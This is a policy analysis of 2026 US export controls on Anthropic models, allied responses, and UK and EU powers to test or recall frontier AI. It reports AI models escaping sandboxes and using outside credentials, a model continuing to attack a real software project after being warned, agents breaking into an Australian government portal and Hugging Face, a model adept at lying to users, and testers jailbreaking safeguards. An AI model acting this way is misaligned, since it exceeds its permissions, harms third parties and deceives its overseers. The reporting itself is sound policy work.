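The government's tone was calmer in the House of Lords on 16 June. A minister told peers that Britain was "not a bystander" in AI security, according to Hansard, and cited AISI's access to both models before their release. She said the government was in touch with Washington but would not comment on US export control decisions. AISI's early access is good evidence that developers respect its work, but not that Britain can keep a model available, because AISI reportedly lost access along with everyone else.

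Downing Street had less reason than most to be surprised, because the prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, had predicted in her 2019 doctoral thesis that governments would use tools such as export controls to restrict AI companies, according to Key in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. The government remained worried after access to the models was restored. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to a later account in Minval Politika.

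### The European Union, Canada and other partners

In the European Commission's initial response, Thomas Regnier, its spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported on 14 June. He called the risks from such models a shared challenge for all countries and companies. He also said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

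By 22 June the EU was also lobbying for an exemption, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). American and European officials had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, but the US government had not committed to anything.

French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other sciences, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). IO+ also writes that the cut-off severely disrupted European research. That is hard to believe of Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, but Baptiste's worry about future cut-offs does not depend on how much research this one disrupted.

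Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that it would be wrong to accept the situation without diversifying (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). Carney, a former central banker, compared the risk to the 2008 financial crisis, when losses spread between connected institutions. He wanted countries and companies to have "redundancy and diversity" in AI (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026). He also said that Canadian and American officials were still sharing information and that Washington had told Canada about its concerns with the models.

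India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended the G7 summit as a guest, argued there that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Clubic cites a Financial Times list of countries whose organisations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The list includes India, Japan, Australia and South Korea, so defenders in all four countries stood to lose access to the model.

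### The G7 summit in Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised the trusted partner idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The partners could have been countries or companies. Supporters said they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. A White House official replied that the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on its security concerns with Anthropic.

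President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, made a similar point in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). He said the order showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

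This was probably the allies' best argument, but customers can only leave if they have an alternative. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. But he thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

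European leaders avoided a public quarrel with Washington. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely, because their financial systems were connected. German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with the United States but said Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

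The companies wanted to keep their foreign customers. Over lunch on 17 June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Carney could support the alliance and still want more suppliers, since Canada would need American models for years even if it built its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", although one government had made a rule for all those citizens five days earlier.

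In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not agree on a trusted partner scheme. Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

### What each government had when the controls ended

| Government | What it wanted | Position at the end of June |
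|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | An exemption, according to press reports | No exemption |
| European Union | Equal treatment for partners, an exemption and access to Mythos | No exemption; talks with Anthropic continued, and the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| France | Wider access to Mythos, without the threat of a sudden cut-off | No agreement |
| Canada | More suppliers and an American-led alliance | Information from Washington about its concerns |
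| India | Unrestricted access for democracies | No agreement |

Regnier said on 1 July that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). This gave European defenders another advanced tool during the suspension, but the order never covered OpenAI's model, so the access was not a concession on Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Some foreigners regained access to Mythos 5 before the controls ended. Lutnick's letter of 26 June covered the foreign staff of approved American organisations, so a British engineer at one of them could have used the model before the British government could. The controls ended for everyone four days later, as officials had hinted to The Telegraph. By then American agencies had accepted Anthropic's fixes, and there is no evidence that allied lobbying made any difference.

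Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, which is not in the G7, asked for a say in future decisions. He told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" and apply similar standards, so that nobody would have rules imposed on them. Taking part would also have given partners notice of a restriction. Britain and the EU did not appear to get such notice in June.

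### The case for and against a ban on all foreigners

The United States was using a power that most governments claim, which is to stop their own companies from exporting something dangerous, even to a friendly buyer. The EU takes a similar view of its own authority. Regnier told reporters on 1 July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in talks with Washington about technology. If the EU may decide which models enter its market, it can hardly deny the United States' right to control exports of American models.

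One peer defended the order in the Lords, saying that US officials had found security flaws, had used the law available to them and had no "sinister or hidden agenda". He pointed out that American companies had lost access to the models too. The administration also called the order a security measure, and one US official said that fixing the jailbreak could end the stand-off, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

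On that view, exempting Britain would have been illogical, because a jailbreak works as well from London as from anywhere else and the risk of diversion through British accounts would have remained. The exemption might not have helped ordinary customers quickly either. The New York Post described it as covering British nationals and companies, and Anthropic still had no reliable way to tell who was British.

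Allied governments replied that the order punished America's friends. It applied equally to a German hospital and a Chinese military laboratory, although the regulation Lutnick cited names a short list of hostile countries. The New York Times, quoted by DW, called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop even Anthropic's own staff in Canada or Britain from using the models. Von der Leyen's remark about connected financial systems adds the practical objection that American banks may also suffer if criminals break into a European bank that has lost its best defensive tool.

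The American argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anyone could open a Fable account, so exempting a whole country would have given unvetted people access. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, and on 26 June Lutnick showed that he could approve such organisations by name. He could have added a few allied cybersecurity agencies to the same list.

### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

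After the order, politicians in London, Brussels and Paris called for more AI sovereignty, broadly a country's ability to use and govern AI without another state's consent. They disagreed about what sovereignty requires. On 16 June, a member of the Lords complained that the British government had never made its definition clear, and asked whether it meant owning all the hardware, software and data, or something less.

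The most demanding response is to build a national model. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that the United States would restrict access again and that Britain should not rely on Chinese open-weight models either. He wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, to lead the training of a British model, and disclosed that he advises the institute. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin also argued that Europe had to develop and run its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Inside Telecom's *Washington Anthropic Models Ban Shatters G7 Trust* quotes the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, as saying that France could not rely on foreign powers' tools.

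A model on British servers, under British control, would have kept working in June, but it might not have been good enough. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said that Europe could not compete with the United States in building models like Mythos. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral of France, was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

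The British government prefers to build leverage. In the week of the order, Narayan told London Tech Week that sovereignty did not mean owning every layer of the technology. Britain needed enough leverage to make its own choices on the technologies that matter, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). The minister in the Lords said this meant supplying "technologies that no one else can live without", and thought specialised AI chips were among the most promising. In theory, the US government would hesitate to cut off a country whose products American companies needed.

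British start-ups have yet to sell their chips in large numbers, so those chips could not have given Britain leverage in June. The companies Britain is backing may also depend on the United States. The minister named Ineffable Intelligence as one of the government's sovereign investments, and Chandler reports that the company had just agreed to develop its models on Google's cloud. Europe did have something to offer the United States, and in late June, with the controls still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and supply chains for AI. If they asked for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in return, they did not get either model until everyone else did.

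Others accept that allies will depend on American AI and want that dependence to be predictable. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy said that a country can be sovereign without being self-sufficient, as long as it can keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. Röttger wanted Europe to secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Britain already has this kind of dependence in defence because, as Key points out, its Trident nuclear weapons rely on American technical support and political backing.

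An export order overrides an ordinary contract, so the commitment would have to come from the US government. That is why Röttger wanted to back it with trade threats. Britain had already agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States to cooperate more closely on science and technology, but Key reported that it was "on ice" when the order came.

Oliver Ilott, a senior official at Britain's science and technology ministry, told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the easiest country to deploy overseas models in. This makes sense if British companies need the best tools now, but it will also increase the number of companies that an American order can disrupt.

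### The "Europe 2031" forecast

About a day before the order, a group of European researchers and investors published *Europe 2031*, a report on how Europe might lose access to advanced AI. According to Key's article, *Europe 2031* mainly argues that once demand for AI outgrows the world's supply of computing power, the United States will ration access to the best models according to its alliances. Britain would be in the top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most other European countries would be in the second tier.

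The paper was right that the United States might cut off its allies. But the order of 12 June distinguished only between Americans and non-Americans, with no advantage for Five Eyes members. Judith Dada, an investor who co-wrote the paper, told Key that even some committed opponents of Brexit were privately glad that Britain could negotiate directly with Washington. In June Britain and the EU negotiated separately, and neither got an exemption.

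Access for testing fits the forecast better. AISI had the first Mythos model from its announcement in April, while the EU's cybersecurity agency did not use Mythos until September. AISI's expertise may explain the earlier access as well as the intelligence partnership does. Britain's advantage was also fragile. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It reinstated access in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

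OpenAI's later partnerships with NATO and with the French, German and Polish cybersecurity agencies do not follow the predicted tiers either. Companies can give second-tier countries advanced tools when Washington does not object.

The paper also expected a shortage of computing power to cause such restrictions. The US government justified its restrictions in 2026 by citing jailbreaks, hostile intelligence services and the need to review models first, and did not mention a shortage. Anthropic's July limits on Fable 5 may have reflected one, but they applied to American subscribers too.

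## Can one government decide when another may test a model?

In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. The request had no legal force, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. The Trump administration reportedly dropped the request in October, and AISI has since tested a new Anthropic model before its release. The United States could delay British tests because the developers are American and had good reasons not to refuse.

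### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for American organisations only, without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report that similar organisations in the United States did get access. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

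AISI's staff could presumably still use Fable 5.1, Anthropic's public version of the same model, as any customer could. But Fable's safeguards block much of what AISI's cyber ranges measure, so the staff would have learnt little about what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards.

An outside tester might have looked into how often Mythos 5.1 escapes from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic later reported figures from its own test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. At least on this test, Mythos 5.1 was better behaved than Mythos 5, the model AISI had tested in June, but it still escaped often. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net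 Security.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in his letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that AISI's relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. By this reasoning, AISI can miss a model between big advances as long as it tests the models that represent those advances.

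This is reasonable for a body that cannot test everything, and GPT-6 Astra did turn out to be a big advance. But AISI did not choose to skip Mythos 5.1, and it is hard to know whether a model is a big advance without testing it. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an industrial range that the April version had failed, which showed AISI how much one update can matter.

Parliament was struggling to question AISI at the time. On 7 September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested almost two months earlier had not been confirmed until that week. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence about AI and the workforce rather than Mythos 5.1, but the delay did not help MPs find out how AISI's access was changing.

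### The request, and how long it lasted

Politico reported the White House's request on Thursday 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Both companies refused to comment, and the White House did not answer reporters' questions (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

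The news was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met President Trump in New York two days earlier and had spent the week at the United Nations proposing that AISI play a leading role in AI safety. Business Standard reported that British officials played down the effect of the request, but some had already told the Financial Times privately that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers.

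On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

The Politico and Telegraph reports appeared 17 days apart, but the request was older. No public document gives its date. If the request explains why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, officials must have made it by 1 September, at least 40 days before the reported reversal. A senior administration official told Politico that having the US review models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests an even earlier start.

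OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and AISI had already tested Astra by then, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. US agencies may have finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before the release, or OpenAI may have received the request too late or ignored it. AISI also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June, but that doesn't disprove the official's claim, because American testers could have gone first.

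News reports also differ on how strict the request was. LBC calls it a ban, and NDTV Profit describes a policy that "required White House approval". Politico, which broke the story, reported a request to wait until US agencies had tested the models. According to the Reuters summary, developers were not to share new models with AISI before release. Under Politico's version, AISI could still test a model before its public release if the US agencies finished in time.

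### Why a request was enough

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained how it responded to the request. But both had a fairly clear incentive to comply, because the government had shown in June what could happen to a company that refused.

Officials said Anthropic received its export order after turning down a request, while OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and received no order. The government had also kept the right to reimpose its controls on Anthropic.

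The government could have tried to use the same power to stop AISI's tests, since AISI is a foreign body. Its legal case would have been weak for a hosted model, but Anthropic had already complied once rather than fight in court. Nobody has reported that officials threatened to send such a letter in September.

Anthropic also wanted the US government's cooperation because the two were still coordinating to bring Mythos 5.1 to more partners. Some of those partners were paying customers, unlike AISI, and an argument over AISI's access could have delayed access for everyone else.

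Refusing AISI harmed Anthropic much less than an export order would have. AISI has no power to demand a model, and the British government did not threaten to punish the company. Anthropic gave up free work by some of the best testers available, who had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours in June. Without their testing, a jailbreak nobody had caught might surface months later, whereas an export order would have lost the company customers the same day.

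Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI simply because it was giving the model only to Americans. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get the model either. But Anthropic's decision to exclude foreigners itself seems to have depended on talks with the US government, so even under this explanation, the government seems to have influenced AISI's access.

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed because of the dispute. But the request showed how little AISI's agreements with developers protect its access to models. AISI had not broken the agreements, and developers could delay its access without cancelling them.

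### What AISI has received since

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the restored access in a speech in London on 12 October. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he cited conversations with the Americans rather than a written agreement.

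The best evidence that the change was real is that AISI tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them on 9 November. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, also tested it before release. Anthropic had therefore returned to its earlier practice within a month of Narayan's speech.

AISI and Anthropic had kept working together in the meantime. On 23 October they published reviews of the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. That work did not require access to a new model, so it is better evidence of their working relationship than of the reversal.

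On 1 December AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both had completed "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest cyber range so far, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It is unclear whether AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before or after its release.

| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
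|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes | A minister's statement in Hansard |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No | De Zoete's letter, reported by Mint |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes | The same letter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AISI was testing it in October; timing unclear | Narayan's announcement |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Yes, the underlying model | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December; timing unclear | Infosecurity Magazine |

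Gemini 4 Argon is weaker evidence of a reversal than Narayan suggested, because it is a Google model and the reports of the White House's request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The public list is probably incomplete. When an MP asked in January which developers had given AISI early access to their newest models, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Hansard. AISI may have tested some unlisted models and missed others. This secrecy helps developers share unreleased products, but the public might not notice if a foreign government asked developers to stop sharing them. People found out in September because Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations and reporters asked about AISI.

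In the same speech, Narayan planned to argue that Britain must develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI, LBC reported. For this purpose, the government had by June set aside £500 million to invest in British AI companies and £1.1 billion for its AI hardware plan, but this funding does not give Britain a right to test American models.

### Should American systems come first?

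The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. A model that finds software flaws will find them in the US government's many networks. A government would naturally want to know about flaws in its own systems before more people can use the model to find them.

AISI's results help explain the worry. Its Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that produces commercially sensitive research. The range has stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI spent five months building and securing it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a little over five hours without human help, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Both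 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

In some ways the tests were easier than attacking a real network, because nobody was defending the range and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI nevertheless described the results as a floor for what the models can do.

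Giving a model to AISI also carries some risk, because its tests have gone wrong. During the July evaluation, Mythos 5 kept attacking the real software project even after testers told it that its target was a real person who was not part of the test (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An American official could fairly ask whether AISI should tighten its procedures before it receives the next model. The official who spoke to Politico did not make this argument, and American companies have had similar accidents.

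Still, the official's reason does not fit what happened to Mythos 5.1 very well. Anthropic gave American organisations access to the model on 1 September. AISI still did not have it when Politico's story appeared more than three weeks later. Whatever US agencies needed to do before others could use the model, they had already let outside customers have it. A few dozen vetted testers in an allied government were hardly a greater danger to American networks than companies with the same model.

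The White House's argument also applies to Britain, because a government that gets a model later starts repairing its systems later. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to repair them faster. By December, separate AI-assisted attacks had already hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to RFJ.

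A second tester is useful for the Americans too. AISI and the private firms that attacked Fable 5's safeguards in June got different results because different testers try different attacks. Problems that AISI finds before a release are easier for the developer to fix than those it finds afterwards. AISI can also turn its results into advice quickly. After the Zero Energy tests, Haigh told organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any systems they could not patch or monitor.

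One government does not have to finish testing before another can start. The British and American institutes tested models together before release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found to be behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability, according to the AI Security Institute. If US agencies fear that a particular flaw will leak, they can ask both sets of testers to keep it secret. A short delay might be justified for a model with an unusual ability to attack American military networks, but the reported request covered every new model and had no public time limit.

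### The agent in the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. In the same week as Politico's report about AISI, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Business Standard called the incident one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own.

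Mint lists the Australian website among the systems that AI models reportedly attacked during testing. A developer's own test in one country was enough to cause a security breach in another, without a customer buying the model or a criminal jailbreaking it. Rules about who may use a model after its release would not have prevented the breach.

The case is a problem for the idea that the United States can secure its own systems first and then share. Review by American agencies might protect American networks while an agent under test has already entered another country's. During the months between the breach and the notification, Australian officials could not check what the agent had read or look for the same weakness in other portals.

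But the breach is not strong evidence for giving models to AISI earlier. AISI tests the models developers send it, usually shortly before launch, but an agent can escape long before that, during training or internal testing. Neither Mint nor Business Standard identifies the model, so it is unclear whether AISI had it at the time. AISI's own July tests also show that an outside tester can cause the same kind of accident.

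Australia mainly needed to be told what had happened. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If reports go only to American officials, the next foreign government affected will depend on those officials or the company to inform it.

### Who would carry out the American review?

If allies have to wait for an American review, they depend on how quickly and how well the Americans do it. CAISI, the civilian agency for this work, has a budget of $10 million a year. It has no permanent director, so the head of its parent institute also runs it, according to the Associated Press.

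In August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies seldom ask for more funding for those who inspect them, so this is fairly good evidence that the centre was short of resources, although OpenAI may also prefer a strong federal tester to stricter regulation.

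Testing is difficult even for a well-funded body. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, so they record a success even if an agent makes a serious mistake while booking the right flight.

Former officials say that CAISSI's staff now answer informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

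Allies face a further difficulty because the September request also came from a White House office. If the White House both decides that a partner must wait for the review and directs the people doing it, it can make the partner wait as long as it likes. It could leave the review unfinished without having to refuse anyone, and with no published reports, AISI would have trouble telling a slow test from a political delay.

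The National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more money and staff than CAISI, has taken a key role in the US government's voluntary testing programme. In August its deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The American government can therefore do more than CAISI's small budget suggests, particularly when it tests whether a model could break into secret networks.

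Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gives the NSA its role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security officials build the order's classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. The NSA director sets the standards and makes the final decision on whether a model meets them. A model that does is a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access to it.

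The author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the same official writes the test and marks it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards independently. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. An extra assessor would take time, but Liu thinks the delay is manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. She also wants public criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

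The order is a poor basis for the September request. According to Liu, it gives American agencies early access to models but does not tell developers to withhold them from allied testers. The senior official who defended the request cited a policy and the companies' nationality, not the order.

The 30-day limit could also leave AISI no time to test a model before the developer's trusted partners began using it. This would happen if AISI had to wait for the review to end, and the developer gave the government the full 30 days and then sent the model straight to those partners. In June, AISI's testers were still working on their jailbreak of Fable 5 when Anthropic launched the model. A developer could postpone its launch to give AISI time to test, but its competitors might not do the same.

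The classified benchmark also covers less than AISI's work because it measures only cyber abilities. AISI also tests safeguards against biological misuse and checks whether models behave harmfully without being asked to. CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to study some of these other risks, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. Even if Britain trusted the NSA completely, it could not use a secret NSA score to decide whether its hospitals should rely on a model unless Washington shared the reasons behind the score.

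## Should a safety institute be able to block or delay a release?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, AISI's testers had already found a way past some of its safeguards and were still working on it, but they could not make the company wait. Members of both houses of Parliament now want a British public body to have more control. A government could demand a model for testing, delay its release while the tests continue, or withdraw it from the national market after release.

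AISI has none of these three powers, and neither does CAISI, the US testing centre. The Commerce Department can cut off foreign users through export law, but CAISI cannot. The European Commission can demand access to a model and have it withdrawn, but it has no general power to hold a model back until someone has tested it.

### How the EU can act against a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because of "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so officials should hear about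 it before customers do.

The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions with the provider. It can then request documents and information, and if the answers don't show whether the provider is complying, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give reasons for requesting access and set a deadline.

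Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". That condition does not apply to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may request a recall without evaluating the model first, though a provider would probably dispute that in court. If a provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

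The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation or gives misleading information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the US export order in June.

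The Act is less clear about models that are not yet on sale. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a market launch, though not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market.

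### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about safety and others about copyright.

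Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a journalist's question about the escaped OpenAI agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not used these powers. In October, Hardwareluxx found no ruling that any company had broken the Act and no penalty for doing so.

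The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learnt of some from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Punto Informatico had already called the inquiries an investigation, but Virkkunen said investigations could still follow.

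Three months is not long for a new regulator, and asking questions first is sensible. But nobody yet knows whether the Commission would recall a model that European companies rely on, or how quickly it could.

### The case for a British law

In the Lords debate of 16 June, one peer asked ministers to give AISI a statutory power "to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous frontier AI models in the UK", according to Hansard. Another wanted AISI to draw up "red lines" for AI systems used in Britain, and asked that ministers include them in their promised AI Bill. The first peer got some details of AISI's findings on Fable 5 wrong, but the argument for this power does not depend on them.

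The argument gained force in September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It recommended prior approval for high-risk AI systems, an independent oversight body and a legal basis for AISI, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers also asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

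The most detailed proposal comes from a House of Commons committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

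Both sides can cite OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Fladgate reports that internal tests had shown the model was adept at lying to users, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision shows that a developer can hold back a model without a law requiring it to. But OpenAI had set that bar itself, and another company might have released the same model.

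### The government's position

The minister who answered in the Lords preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. That works for questions such as whether a hospital may use a chatbot to read scans, but less well for the release of a frontier model, which hospitals, banks and power companies may all start using in the same week.

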